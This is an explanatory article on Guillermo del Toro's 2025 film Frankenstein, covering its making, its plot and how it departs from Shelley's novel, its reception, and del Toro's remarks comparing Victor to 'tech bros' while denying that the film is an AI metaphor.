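# Guillermo del Toro's Frankenstein (2025) and his remarks on AI

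## What is the film, and how did it come to be made?

*Frankenstein* (2025) is a Gothic film that the Mexican director Guillermo del Toro wrote, directed and co-produced for the streaming company Netflix. It adapts Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus*. Oscar Isaac plays Victor Frankenstein, a surgeon who assembles a living being out of corpses. Jacob Elordi plays that being, which has no name and is credited as the Creature. Mia Goth plays both Victor's mother and Elizabeth, his brother's fiancée, whom Victor wants for himself. Del Toro had hoped to make the film for decades. While promoting it, he likened Victor's arrogance to that of "tech bros", his phrase for the leaders and promoters of Silicon Valley companies, but said that artificial intelligence (AI) had not been on his mind when he wrote the script. He also rejected generative AI, meaning systems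 that produce text, images, video or music after training on large collections of existing work.

Shelley was eighteen when she began the novel. Her Victor is a student at the university of Ingolstadt who discovers how to give life to dead matter, builds a man about eight feet tall, and runs from it in disgust on the night it wakes. The Creature learns to speak and read by watching a family through a crack in a wall, but people who see it scream or strike it. It kills Victor's small brother, and a servant hangs for the crime. When it meets Victor again, it asks him for a companion of its own kind and promises to go away with her for good. Victor agrees and begins the work, but then tears the second body apart. In revenge, the Creature kills Victor's closest friend and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride. Victor pursues it into the Arctic and dies aboard an explorer's ship. The Creature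 grieves over the body and goes off across the ice, intending to burn itself to death.

### The story as del Toro tells it

The novel tells stories within a story, and del Toro kept that structure. In Terry Gross's interview with him on *Fresh Air* (2025), an American radio programme, he described a short opening in the frozen North, followed by Victor's account and then the Creature's, each with its own colours and camerawork. The Arctic scenes use little colour. Victor's youth looks idealised because he is the one telling it, and the Creature's part resembles a fairy tale. Del Toro changed narrators in the middle of the film to give the audience "a jolt", since earlier versions had dramatised the Creature's history only briefly.

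In 1857, ice traps the *Horisont*, a Danish naval ship bound for the North Pole. The crew find Victor gravely injured nearby, and the Creature attacks the ship, demanding that they hand him over. Captain Anderson drives it into the water with a blunderbuss, and Victor explains how he came to make it. His mother died giving birth to his brother William. His father, a famous physician, treated him harshly, and Victor grew up determined to cure death. The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh expels him for reanimating a corpse, but the demonstration impresses an arms merchant, Henrich Harlander, who offers him unlimited money and an isolated tower to work in. Victor builds a body from dead criminals and soldiers killed in the Crimean War. Harlander, who is dying of syphilis, then reveals that in return he wants Victor to put his brain into the new body. Victor refuses, and Harlander falls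 to his death while trying to sabotage the experiment. The Creature wakes, and Victor marvels at it. But the only word he can teach it is "Victor", and he loses patience, turns cruel and sets fire to the tower with the Creature inside. He hears it calling his name and tries to go back, but the tower explodes before he can reach it, and he loses a leg.

The Creature then boards the ship and tells the captain its side of the story. It escaped the fire and hid in the mill of a family farm, where it secretly supplied firewood, and the family thanked an unseen "Spirit of the Forest". Their blind grandfather befriended it and taught it to speak and read. When wolves attacked the old man, the family thought the Creature had killed him and shot it. It recovered, and understood that it could not die and would always be alone. It went to Victor on the day William was to marry Elizabeth, who had been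 kind to it in the tower, and asked for a companion. Victor refused. In the fight that followed, he fired at the Creature and hit Elizabeth, and William, fatally hurt, called his brother a monster before he died. Victor then hunted the Creature to the Arctic. On the ship, the two make peace as "father" and "son", and Victor dies of his injuries. The Creature frees the ship from the ice, Anderson gives up his expedition and sails for home, and the Creature stands alone in the sunlight.

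### From a television set in Guadalajara

Del Toro saw the Creature on film before he encountered it in print. He grew up in a Catholic family in Guadalajara, and when he was seven he watched James Whale's 1931 *Frankenstein* on television one Sunday after Mass. On *Fresh Air* he said that the moment when Boris Karloff, as the Creature, came through a doorway was like St Paul's experience on the road to Damascus. In Karloff he saw the resurrection of the flesh, ecstasy and stigmata, and the film helped him understand his religion better than church had. He decided then that the Creature would be his "personal messiah".

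Karloff's acting held del Toro more than Whale's direction did. He told Hannah Strong, in *Guillermo del Toro* (2025), an interview for the magazine Little White Lies, that the fragility and much of the pathos came from the actor. He repeated an old anecdote that Karloff was horrified by the scene in which the Creature kills a girl, Maria, by the water, looked for some way to pardon the monster, and disagreed badly with Whale over it. So del Toro sympathized with the Creature from the beginning, some years before he could have had any view of Shelley's version. He was recalling his childhood half a century later, with a film to promote, and the stories have probably become neater in the retelling. His attachment to the Creature is not in doubt, though, because he had been talking about it in public for nearly twenty years.

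Del Toro read the novel at eleven. One passage in particular stayed with him, in which Victor wakes after the night of creation and finds the Creature standing by the bed, looking at him. Del Toro told Gross that he prayed for decades that no other director would film the scene properly before he could.

Del Toro said he first saw the story as a son but, over those decades, came to see it as a father who had caught himself repeating his own father's distance. Kidnappers once held his father for 72 days, and del Toro said that moments from that time appear obliquely in the film, which he called "an autobiography of the soul". *Guillermo del Toro Finds Beauty in the Beast in Frankenstein* (DiLillo, 2025) treats the film as a companion to his stop-motion *Pinocchio* (2022), another story about a father who makes his son. He directed the two films nearly back to back, during a period in which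 both of his parents died. This helps explain why he turned a novel about a scientist and his experiment into a family drama. In *Guillermo del Toro Explains His Adaptation of Frankenstein* (Netflix Tudum, 2025), he called Shelley's book his Bible and said he wanted "to sing it back in a different key".

### Eighteen years of not making it

In 2007 del Toro told an interviewer that he "would kill to make" a faithful version of the novel, a "Miltonian tragedy". Shelley's Creature reads John Milton's *Paradise Lost* and sees itself first in Adam and then in Satan. By January 2008 del Toro was making drawings for the film and had begun notes for a script, which he put aside when Hollywood's writers went on strike. That September he included *Frankenstein* in a three-year deal with Universal Pictures, the studio that had made the Karloff film. By then he was describing his film as "an adventure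 story that involves the creature" and no longer as a direct adaptation.

Del Toro cast Doug Jones, who had played creatures in several of his films, and by 2009 they had begun makeup tests. The first design for the Creature was asymmetrical and closely followed the drawings of Bernie Wrightson, an American artist whose illustrated edition of the novel del Toro loves. Del Toro warned that shooting was at least four years away, and it never began. Jones later said that Universal had shelved the project because of its plans for the Dark Universe, a series of linked monster films.

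The studio's plans cannot fully explain the delay. Del Toro said in 2014 that Universal's chair, Donna Langley, had approached him several times about getting the film going, but that he had held back because it was his dream project. In 2016 he admitted that part of him had "chickened out" of making it for more than 25 years, because once a film is made, good or bad, its director can no longer dream about it. He seems to have been right about how finishing it would affect him. He told Strong that he felt empty for almost a year afterward, compared with a week after a normal film, and that he thought the happiness of the shoot had made the hollowness worse.

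As late as 2020, del Toro was imagining two or three films, if he could get the money. Netflix, with which he had a multi-year deal, revived the project in March 2023, just after his *Pinocchio* won the Academy Award for best animated feature. Andrew Garfield was cast as the Creature, and del Toro spent nine months designing a look for him. Garfield dropped out after the 2023 actors' strike disrupted his schedule. Elordi replaced him in January 2024, which left nine weeks to redesign the Creature for a taller man.

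Del Toro complained to Strong that the creatures in other film versions look like accident victims just out of intensive care. He thought a Victor who had worked on his creation for twenty years would have made something beautiful. The new design had no stitches or bolts. He and the creature designer Mike Hill based the head on models from phrenology, the pseudoscience of reading character from the skull, and the body on anatomical diagrams and a marble statue of a flayed saint. The full makeup took more than ten hours to apply. Filming ran from 4 March to September 2024, mostly on large physical sets in Toronto, with further work in Edinburgh, Arbroath and Stamford.

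### Release, awards and a second version

The film premiered in competition at the Venice film festival on 30 August 2025, Shelley's birthday. It had a limited release in American cinemas on 17 October and was released worldwide on Netflix on 7 November. Its reported budget was $120 million, a large sum for a film that most people would see at home. Del Toro wanted the widest cinema release he could get, but the size of Netflix's audience also excited him, according to *Del Toro's 'Frankenstein' shuns horror for humanity at Venice* (2025), a Reuters report published by Interaksyon.

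Most critics liked the film. Rotten Tomatoes classes 85% of 384 reviews as positive, and Metacritic's weighted average is 78 out of 100. Even some favorable reviews had reservations. KQED's *Guillermo del Toro's 'Frankenstein' Centers a Macabre Adonis* called the film beautiful and worthwhile but "a bit exhausting", and perhaps not a masterpiece.

The Academy's *98th Oscars Nominations Announced* (2026) lists nine nominations for the film: best picture, supporting actor (Elordi), adapted screenplay, cinematography, costume design, makeup and hairstyling, original score, production design and sound. Del Toro was nominated as producer and screenwriter, but not as director. The Academy's *The 98th Academy Awards* records three wins for the film at the ceremony on 15 March 2026: costume design (Kate Hawley), makeup and hairstyling (Hill, Jordan Samuel and Cliona Furey) and production design (Tamara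 Deverell and Shane Vieau). *One Battle after Another* won best picture and adapted screenplay.

The Criterion Collection, which publishes films for home viewing, released a longer version on disc on 27 October 2026. Criterion's *Frankenstein* page describes *Frankenstein: The Reborn Cut* as a 158-minute extended director's cut, and the set also includes the 150-minute version shown in cinemas. The reviewer in ScreenAnarchy's *Guillermo del Toro's Glory, FRANKENSTEIN 4K Review* (2026) had suspected in the cinema that something was missing, but no longer felt that way after seeing the new cut.

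The Reborn Cut adds eight minutes to the film, including one change that matters to any judgement of Victor. Meenan (2026) explains in *Guillermo Del Toro's Frankenstein Director's Cut Totally Changes The Movie* that in the cinema version, the boy Victor suspects his father let his mother die in childbirth. He vows to conquer death and dreams of a "Dark Angel" who promises him the knowledge to do it. His father later dies, apparently of natural causes. In the Reborn Cut, Victor murders him, using a poison recipe from his father's own medical library and dropping the poison into his ear as he sleeps, as Claudius kills the king in *Hamlet*. He does it both to seal his bargain with the angel and to protect little William.

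The murder happens long before the Creature exists and doesn't change how Victor treats the Creature, but it does change Victor's character. In the cinema version, he can be seen as a mistreated son who passes on that mistreatment. In the longer version, he has already killed in secret for the same knowledge he will use to make the Creature, though viewers may also think that a child who poisons a brutal father to save his brother deserves some pity.

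## How does the film show Victor's cruelty and responsibility?

Del Toro's Victor stays with the Creature and has the chance to look after it, but he abuses it instead. In the novel, Victor's first wrong to the Creature is to run away from it.

### From the cellar to the wedding

Victor is delighted with the Creature at first. Catherine Bray, who reviewed the film for the British Film Institute in 2025, compares their first moments together to those of a proud father meeting his baby son. But Victor soon chains the Creature in a basement and grows disappointed with its progress. Bray found that these scenes play like child neglect and abuse despite the fantastical setting. Victor's own father beat and berated him for being weak, and Victor falls back on the same methods when the Creature fails to learn.

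Shelley's Victor abandons the Creature before teaching it anything. In the 1818 text, he works for nearly two years and chooses the features for their beauty, but when the Creature's eyes open, "breathless horror and disgust" fill his heart and he leaves the room. When the Creature stretches out a hand to him at his bedside, he runs again. When he returns the next day and finds his rooms empty, he claps his hands for joy. He cannot bear the Creature's appearance, and he leaves too soon to form any opinion of its mind. In the film, the Creature is handsome and Victor admires his work. As KQED's reviewer Lindsey Bahr noted, he turns against the Creature because he believes it is stupid.

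Victor considers the Creature unintelligent because it can say only "Victor", the one word he has managed to teach it. This shows only that the Creature learns little from him, since it learns more from others. When Elizabeth visits the tower, she treats the Creature kindly and teaches it to say her name. The blind grandfather later teaches it to read and to speak fluently.

Victor is also becoming afraid. The Creature is far stronger than he is, and del Toro used the two actors' difference in height to show this. In the Backstage interview *Guillermo del Toro on ‘Frankenstein,’ Directing Advice, and the Powerful Height Difference*, del Toro pointed to several moments when the Creature towers over Victor but is gentle. He compared the effect to a father noticing that his teenage son has grown taller than him.

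Victor next lies about the death of Harlander, the arms merchant who pays for his work. In Shelley's novel, Victor has no patron and works alone in a room at the top of a house. Harlander keeps his condition to himself and later demands results within a week. His profits from war pay for a body that Victor assembles partly from dead soldiers. Del Toro told Strong that one of his many readings of the pair was as an egotistical film director and his studio, with Harlander promising anything Victor wants and then mentioning that he would like to be the Creature himself. Harlander pressures Victor but bears little of the blame for what Victor does to the Creature, since he dies before it wakes. When William finds the corpse, Victor tells him that the Creature killed Harlander in a fit of rage.

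Del Toro's Victor hides the truth about a death by accusing the Creature of a crime that never took place. Shelley's Victor also hides the truth about one, but in the novel the Creature is the killer. When the servant Justine stands trial for William's murder, Victor does not tell the court that he believes the Creature did it.

After the lie, Victor sends William and Elizabeth away and sets fire to the tower with the Creature inside. Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* (2026), the most hostile of the essays on the film, attributes this to jealousy over Elizabeth's growing closeness to the Creature, and objects that Victor then simply goes on with his life. The essay omits that he tries to go back in and loses a leg. He does feel remorse, but only after he hears the Creature call his name from the fire. The novel has no equivalent scene, and Shelley's Victor wants to destroy the Creature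 only after his brother is dead.

The Creature asks Victor for a companion in both the novel and the film, but the two Victors answer differently. Eileen Hunt, a political scientist who has written a book on the novel, explained in WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* why Shelley's Victor agrees and then changes his mind. At first he thinks he owes the Creature a companion, even though it has already murdered a child. Later he imagines the pair breeding a race that could destroy humanity. Del Toro's Victor also fears that the pair would have offspring, but he refuses at once. He has much less reason for this fear, because the only murder he has accused the Creature of is one he made up.

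In the fight that follows, Elizabeth has her arms around the Creature when Victor fires at it and hits her. Liberties says he shoots her "not exactly by accident". He didn't mean to hit her, but he risked her life by firing when she was so close to the Creature. The Creature carries her to a cave and comforts her as she dies.

### Who does the killing

Del Toro leaves out two of the Creature's victims in the novel, Justine and Victor's friend Henry Clerval, and has Victor kill Elizabeth. William is a grown man in the film and is fatally wounded when he rushes at the Creature.

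The Creature is still violent. Del Toro pointed out to Strong that it kills six sailors, a hunter and many wolves, and said he had moved away from his earlier fables, in which monsters could only be innocent. Bahr's review for KQED mentions torn-off jaws and grown men flying through the air like baseballs. Liberties' charge that del Toro eliminated "the monster's many murders" is therefore fair only for the murders in the book. The film's victims have attacked the Creature or got in its way, whereas Shelley's Creature, with its "insatiable thirst for vengeance", kills people because Victor loves them, though they have done it no harm.

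Del Toro's other large change is that the Creature cannot die. Shelley's Creature expects death on a pyre to end its suffering. In the film, it tries to kill itself with dynamite and survives. On *Fresh Air*, Terry Gross quoted a line in which it tells Victor that death was the only remedy for pain, "and you took that away from me too". When she called its eternal life an endowment, del Toro corrected her, saying the Creature was "cursed". The change makes Victor's refusal to make a companion crueller than it is in the book, because the Creature's loneliness will never end.

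### Father and son

Victor believes he is right almost to the end. Del Toro told Backstage that Victor is "completely certain, all the way to the dynamite being lit", and only then sees his "abysmal mistake". He said people with that kind of certainty, whether politicians or scientists, are the most dangerous people one can meet, and that "something terrible will happen" when somebody has no doubt.

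Victor asks the Creature for forgiveness when they make peace on the ship as father and son. Del Toro was satisfied with the first day's version, in which he had seen Victor accept the Creature, but Isaac asked to play the scene again as his own father. He wanted to be the Creature and his father at once, saying "I see you and I accept you and I ask your forgiveness". Del Toro thought that was a good enough reason to reshoot the scene the next day.

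The Creature forgives Victor, then frees the ship from the ice, even though men on board had shot at the Creature. In del Toro's account, the Creature has until this point only reacted, loving those who are kind to it and hating those who hurt it. Freeing the ship is its first free choice and its "first human act after forgiveness". The last image, of the Creature with the sun on its face, recalls Victor's lesson in the tower that the sun is life. The Creature accepts that it will be alone and broken for ever.

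The novel ends in nearly the opposite way. In his last days, Shelley's Victor examines his past conduct and does not "find it blameable". He admits that passion may still mislead him, but again asks Walton, the explorer who has taken him in, to kill the Creature. Victor is dead by the time the Creature arrives and asks his pardon. In del Toro's film, Victor asks the Creature for pardon while both are still alive.

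Del Toro told Backstage that after he became a father he went on behaving like a son, as Victor does, and that the film was also a way of telling his children he was sorry. On *Fresh Air* he spoke of stopping a "lineage of pains", and jokingly called the film a parable of the prodigal father. In the film, a son forgives his wayward father, reversing the roles in the biblical parable.

The Creature is the best evidence against reading the film as an excuse for inherited cruelty. Bahr's summary, that all men are "products and victims of their own fathers", comes close to that reading. Victor, the Creature's father, chained it up and tried to burn it alive, which is worse than anything he suffered as a boy, yet the Creature ends the pattern. Victor could have ended it too, and he had chances to do so in the tower and again on the day of the wedding.

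Bray doubts that Victor ever really repents. She describes his guilt as an ego trip and thinks he mistakes self-pity for remorse, as when he cries that he rarely felt remorse before but now feels "little else". Elizabeth remarks playfully that he delights in playing the victim, "like every tyrant", and Bray thinks she is more right than she knows. Bray would have preferred to see the Creature tear him limb from limb. Del Toro plainly means the repentance to be real, since he compared it to the ending of his *Nightmare Alley* (2021), whose hero is wrong about everything until the last ten seconds and can then "finally purge himself". But Victor gives up nothing more by apologizing, since he is dying and has already lost Elizabeth and William, while the harm he did to the Creature has no end.

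### Foresight, care and owning up

Victor has at least three separate duties: to foresee what his work will do, to care for the being he has made, and to admit fault when things go wrong. A person can fail in one of these and still meet another. For example, an inventor may fail to predict a disaster but respond well when it happens, or may plan carefully and then lie about the results. Victor does so much wrong that it is easy to treat all of it as one fault, usually arrogance.

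Victor admits his lack of foresight when he wails, "I had never considered what would come after creation!" He shows it early on, when he takes Harlander's money without knowing the condition attached to it. He has wanted to defeat death since boyhood, but it seems never to have occurred to him that someone would have to live in a body that couldn't die. In the novel, Victor does think before he acts, but about the wrong things. He hesitates for a long time over how to use his discovery, weighing whether he has the skill to make a man or should begin with something simpler. He makes the Creature eight feet tall because small parts would slow him down. He also imagines how grateful his new species will be: "No father could claim the gratitude of his child so completely" as he would deserve theirs.

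Most of Victor's cruelty in the film is a failure to care for the Creature. He chains it, loses patience with its lessons, tries to kill it in a fire, and later refuses it a companion. None of this follows from his failure to look ahead. He may not have foreseen the Creature, but once it stood in front of him he could have been patient with it, as Elizabeth and the blind man are, although neither of them made it or owes it anything. In Shelley's novel, Victor sees this duty clearly only after William and Justine are dead. Before he hears the Creature's story on the glacier, he feels for the first time what a creator owes his creature, and thinks, "I ought to render him happy before I complained of his wickedness".

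Victor most plainly fails to take responsibility when he lies about Harlander. He fails again when he hunts the Creature to the Arctic after a death that he himself caused. He partly confesses to the captain, but he still hopes to destroy the Creature, and the captain needs the Creature's account to complete the confession. Victor takes full responsibility only in the last conversation. Del Toro treats him most generously at this point in the story, which is where Shelley is hardest on her Victor.

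The two captains also respond differently to what they have heard. Del Toro's Anderson chooses to give up his expedition, while Shelley's Walton turns for home resentfully because his crew insist on it. Shelley's Victor, barely able to stand, has urged the sailors to keep going north, telling them to "be men, or be more than men". He has just described how his own ambition ruined him, but he doesn't recognize the same ambition in what he is asking of them.

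In the film, Victor's three duties don't conflict. Nobody would have suffered if he had looked ahead, been kind and told the truth. In the novel, foresight and care conflict over the companion. The dying Victor says he was bound to secure the Creature's happiness as far as he could, but that his duty to his fellow human beings was greater, because more happiness and misery depended on it. He may be wrong, and he is certainly flattering himself, but a reader who has followed the murders can't easily dismiss his argument. Hunt thinks destroying the companion was "tyrannical and murderous", however good Victor's intentions. Liberties sees his refusal as "a brave attempt to take personal responsibility".

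### Has del Toro made it too easy?

Liberties accuses del Toro of throwing this conflict away. Shelley's parents were radicals, and the essay places the novel in their argument with conservatives after the French Revolution, over whether people are good by nature and made violent by oppression, or dangerous by nature and in need of restraint. The Creature takes the radicals' side when it claims that misery made it a fiend and that happiness would make it good again. Victor has to decide whether to believe this from someone who has strangled a five-year-old. He had loving parents and has never been lonely, so he cannot imagine what he has done to the Creature, and he does his first great harm without malice. In the essay's view, del Toro removes the moral problem and leaves "just good guys and bad guys" by giving Victor a brutal father and a rival in love, and by taking the murders away from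 the Creature.

Critics who liked the film better noticed something similar. Bahr wrote for KQED that del Toro's love for the Creature may have stripped it of the complexities that made Shelley's character so fascinating. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* calls the film "unambivalent in its sympathy" for the Creature. Screen Daily's warm review contrasts an "ethically hideous" Victor with a "beautifully innocent" Creature. Looper's *Frankenstein Review* lists as a drawback that the revenge feels too soft, but it is favorable about the changes to Victor and describes Elordi as close to the Creature of the book.

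Other critics don't think the film betrays the novel. Bray praises it for understanding that at its core *Frankenstein* is "a cautionary tale about awful parenting". Scott Collura of the entertainment site IGN told WBUR that del Toro had added his own concerns but stayed "pretty faithful" to the book, and Screen Daily's reviewer didn't think he had significantly reimagined it. These critics and the essayist are largely judging different things. The film keeps the neglectful maker. It also keeps the Creature that grows up, learns to speak and accuses him, which earlier film versions often left out. But it changes almost everything the Creature is guilty of, and much of the novel's argument depends on that guilt.

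The Creature begs Victor for a companion because it is immortal. Elizabeth will grow old and die, like anyone else who is ever kind to it, and only another being like itself could stay. The essay is too hard on the film when it calls this request difficult to understand on the grounds that Victor tried to kill the Creature and Elizabeth already loves it.

The larger complaint is right, I think most readers of the novel would agree, about what Victor owes.

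Viewers can easily side with the film's Creature, while Shelley's readers have to ask what a maker owes to something that has murdered a child. Del Toro's harder question is the one he put to Strong, whether people can understand and forgive each other "even when we do horrid acts". The Creature faces this question more than Victor does. Del Toro's Victor chains the Creature, lies about it and sets it on fire, whereas Shelley's abandons it in a panic. The film's Creature forgives Victor in a single conversation.

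## Is the film about AI, and what did del Toro say of technologists?

At the Venice press conference on 30 August 2025, a few hours before the premiere, a reporter asked del Toro whether the film was a metaphor for artificial intelligence and whether people should be cautious in using the technology (Parra 2025, *Del Toro's Frankenstein, "No More Urgent Task then to Remain Human"*). The fullest version of his reply is in The Independent's *Guillermo del Toro insists new Frankenstein film is not AI metaphor*, which took it from Variety: "It's not intended as a metaphor for that." He said that the novel's central question is what makes us human, and that his film defends people's right to remain imperfect. He then said he was afraid of "natural stupidity", not artificial intelligence. In Reuters's version, he added that stupidity is "much more abundant".

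Reuters also reported that he had not been thinking about AI when he wrote the script. That is the agency's paraphrase, and he may have been less definite. The claim is still plausible, because he had wanted to make the film long before generative AI existed, and much of its family story comes from his own life. In Lyon six weeks later, he addressed the novel's question of what it means to be human. He said in Euronews' *Lumière Film Festival* (2025) that it is "to ask for forgiveness and to be able to forgive".

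He did not define natural stupidity, but he probably meant something close to the dangerous certainty he described to Backstage. It can't mean a lack of intelligence, because his Victor is a brilliant surgeon. Parra found the line funny at first and alarming a day or two later, since stupidity does more damage when the stupid hold power. Del Toro had power in mind that day too. When Elordi named "men in suits" as the monsters of the present, del Toro added, "Very well tailored ones", according to the critic Emanuel Levy's website. He has since used the phrase more broadly. IANS's *Guillermo del Toro speaks up on AI and threats to creative freedom* (2026) reported that he called AI itself a form of natural stupidity at a Hollywood dinner in June 2026.

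### "It did and it didn't"

On *Fresh Air* on 23 October 2025, Terry Gross told del Toro that the Creature is in some ways like AI, because man creates it, it then lives on its own, and it can destroy man without quite understanding what it is doing. She then asked him what he thought about AI and whether it had informed the film.

Del Toro's answer about AI was "It did and it didn't". It didn't because natural stupidity concerned him more, he said, but he had wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". He described Victor as "kind of blind, creating something without considering the consequences", and said "we have to take a pause and consider where we're going".

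NPR's written highlights, which Michigan Public (2025) carried, omit the question and the opening of del Toro's answer, "It did and it didn't". They begin at "My concern is not artificial intelligence", as does the clip that WBUR played a week later on its discussion programme *On Point*. Cut this way, the remark sounds like a statement of the film's purpose, but in the full exchange del Toro is qualifying a comparison that Gross had suggested.

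In an interview with WIRED, del Toro extended his criticism of "tech bros", in whom he sees Victor, to politicians, artists and film directors. He presumably included himself among the directors, since he had told Strong that Victor and his patron could be an egotistical film-maker and his studio. He also told WIRED that Shelley's novel is not anti-science.

Interviewers tend to conflate two analogies, one between the Creature and AI and another between Victor and the people who build AI. Del Toro's statements mostly agree once these are separated. He declined the first at Venice, and when Gross offered it again, he replied with the second. A writer can give a character the manner of a technology executive without making the character's invention stand for a technology. The Reuters paraphrase is harder to reconcile with this, since "It did" implies that something to do with AI had reached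 the film. But much of Victor's arrogance also comes from Isaac's performance, which came after the script, and "tech bros" includes many people who have nothing to do with AI.

Viewers can find things in a film that its director didn't intend. Scott Collura told WBUR that it was "very fair" to read this one as being about AI, and noted that many people see Whale's 1931 version as a war veteran's response to mechanized killing. The comparison between the Creature and a thinking machine is nearly as old as the novel. Eileen Hunt said on the same programme that newspapers of the late 1820s and 1830s were already using Frankenstein as a metaphor for the calculating machines of Charles Babbage, the English inventor. In an opinion piece on the film, Kelly McKinney likewise treats AI as a creation that reflects our intelligence along with "our biases, our blind spots and our hubris".

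The Creature makes a poor warning against making creatures, because it is gentle until somebody hurts it and it ends by forgiving its maker. *The Missed Opportunity of Guillermo del Toro's 'Frankenstein'* (2026), an essay from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, argues that the growth of AI was the one good reason to adapt the book again in 2025, and that del Toro has "nothing to say on this front" because he made the Creature so sympathetic. The essay treats as a failure what del Toro had announced at Venice, but he and his critic hardly differ about what is in the film.

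### Getting children right first

After calling for a pause, del Toro told Gross that if people have to teach an AI to think "in ones and zeros", he would love for one generation to raise children right, "one time". No generation has managed this worldwide, which he called, "in a way", our biggest failure. He said ones and zeros carry the information but miss the "alchemy of emotion, spirituality and feeling". He did not rule out reproducing that alchemy, but said "we have it readily available with the next generation of children", and that this is why Victor and the Creature act out a father-son relationship.

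Del Toro is arguing that people put enormous effort into making a new kind of mind while they keep failing the children they already have. Victor is the extreme case. He spends a fortune on making a son out of corpses and lightning, then lacks the patience to teach him a second word. Because del Toro sees bad parenting in both, he could connect AI with his film while denying that the film was about AI.

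The argument is a weak reason not to build AI. No generation will raise every child well, so waiting for that would mean waiting forever, and it is not obvious that an engineer's work on AI makes any child's upbringing worse. The remark works better as a warning about character. A person who loses his temper with a helpless child will probably not do well with an artificial one. Del Toro also allows that feeling might be reproduced in a machine, which leaves open the possibility that machines will one day need kindness too.

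Hunt took that further step on WBUR. Citing the French philosopher Bruno Latour, she said that if we think of artificially intelligent beings as our children, we have an obligation to give them an environment in which they can develop humanely. She also cited the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who proposed in 1948 that people train intelligent machines the way they bring up children. Hunt reads the novel as a study of child abuse and, like del Toro, rejects the view that Shelley was against science. She hopes we might find a way forward if we learned to cherish what we make, while del Toro would rather people began with the children they already have.

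Other writers took a similar lesson from the story. According to The Star's *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate* (2025), Shelley's warning is "don't walk away from what you create", and the choice that matters comes after the creation. Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) also finds the film most interesting after the Creature's eyes open, when the question becomes what Victor owes it. The advice not to walk away suits the novel better than the film, where the Creature would have been better off if Victor had left it with Elizabeth.

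### The surgeon and his investor

The film's closest parallel to Silicon Valley is its treatment of money. Collura described Harlander to WBUR as "essentially a venture capitalist" with selfish reasons for funding Victor's experiments. Engadget's *Guillermo del Toro delivers a Frankenstein for the tech bro era* goes further and calls Victor practically the template for the type, a man who did it all for bragging rights.

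ArtReview's *Guillermo del Toro's Technological Sublime* covers the period detail best. Del Toro moved the story forward to the Crimean War, which displayed new inventions from the telegraph to the ironclad warship. Harlander follows Victor around the laboratory with a camera that uses a photographic process only a few years old at the time. He also owns an anatomical preparation of the human lymphatic system, which the film invents as an addition to four real preparations in a London museum. It proves vital to Victor's work, but according to the essay, it might have done much more for humankind outside a profiteer's private collection.

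Even so, Michelle Santiago Cortés gives del Toro little credit for the comparison in the essay, and won't praise him for adapting a novel as prescient as Shelley's. Santiago Cortés writes that every century has its "arrogant tech bros and greasy profiteers", and wonders whether Shelley was already criticizing such people rather than technology as a whole. This is a little unfair. Del Toro added the investor, the tower full of machinery and the deadline, and without them Victor would look much less like the founder of a company. Santiago Cortés also ends up agreeing with del Toro, concluding that AI "has never been the issue" and that the problem lies with the people who built it.

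Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist whom WBUR also interviewed, compared Victor's goal with that of AI developers. He said that making a perfect imitation of a human being is seductive, as it was for Victor, but that it concentrates wealth and power and weakens workers. He would prefer tools that help people do new things. An advantage of his comparison is that it doesn't depend on whether the invention is dangerous or can suffer.

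### Who gets hurt

Engadget's review compares Victor to "tech bros" and gives three examples. It accuses Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of ignoring Facebook's role in promoting genocide in Myanmar, Elon Musk of lying about how well Teslas drive themselves, and Sam Altman's OpenAI of building a search engine that makes things up and learned from stolen content. The review then says that Victor never considered what he owed to the new life form, and asks, "Sound familiar?" The examples don't support that part of the comparison, because they concern harm to the public or to the owners of the content, not cruelty to a product.

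Del Toro's own wording has the same limit. "Without considering the consequences" describes Victor's lack of foresight, but the film is mainly about his cruelty to a being that feels it. The "tech bros" do nothing equivalent unless AI systems can also feel, and del Toro has not said that they can. The novel would have supported his comparison better, because its Creature murders people who had no part in the experiment. Del Toro removed those murders, so the invention causes much less of the harm to bystanders in his film.

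Victor also has no competitors, so he could stop work for a year and only Harlander would object. By contrast, Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who works on AI risk, told WBUR that about five men are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that think as humans do but far more efficiently. Because businesses want the money and armed forces want the power, he said, the race could become a "Manhattan trap" that nobody wins. By DiCarlo's account, Musk said that "we shouldn't be doing this" and then joined in because the others were not going to stop.

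A man who reasons like that has considered the consequences. He may be wrong, but he isn't blind as Victor is, and asking him to pause and reflect won't help much if he has already done so and expects his rivals to carry on. The comparison with Victor fits better where DiCarlo sees plain optimism. He likened the leaders of the race to the film heroines Thelma and Louise driving off a cliff, with the view improving all the way to the edge. The programme had just played a clip in which Zuckerberg predicted that superhuman tools would bring abundance and make the world "a lot funnier". Shelley's Victor shows a similar optimism when he daydreams about the gratitude of his new species.

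Hunt admires del Toro, and called him one of the century's most important scholars of *Frankenstein*, but she thinks "natural" is the wrong word in his phrase "natural stupidity". It suggests that stupidity is part of the human condition. In her view, Shelley was concerned with "moral stupidity", which people create themselves by doing wrong when they could have used their minds to do right. That covers both the executive who sees the danger and the one who doesn't look. It is also the harsher judgement, since people can't be blamed for how nature made them.

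### The refused companion and superintelligence

Hunt thought the scene where Victor destroys the Creature's unfinished companion was the novel's closest link to present arguments about AI. She told WBUR that Victor's fear of a hostile new race is the same thought experiment that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, has made mainstream, in which AI might multiply and improve so fast that people could no longer control it. Word on Fire likewise says it is easy to think of AI in these terms, and quotes the passage at length, including the phrases "race of devils" and "the existence of the whole human race".

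The two cases are similar because a maker must decide before the thing is alive, based on a guess about irreversible harm. But the mechanisms differ. Shelley's Victor fears breeding, which takes generations, and malice, which he has already met in the Creature. DiCarlo fears recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly makes itself more capable. He doesn't assume the system would hate anyone, but he worries that "we don't know what it's going to think of us".

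Hunt was talking about the book and said she had not yet been able to see the film. The film's link to AI is much weaker. The creature's request for a companion is only what Word on Fire calls "a fleeting and forgettable exchange", and the violence that follows soon overshadows it. So del Toro cut short the part of the story closest to the case for fearing superintelligence.

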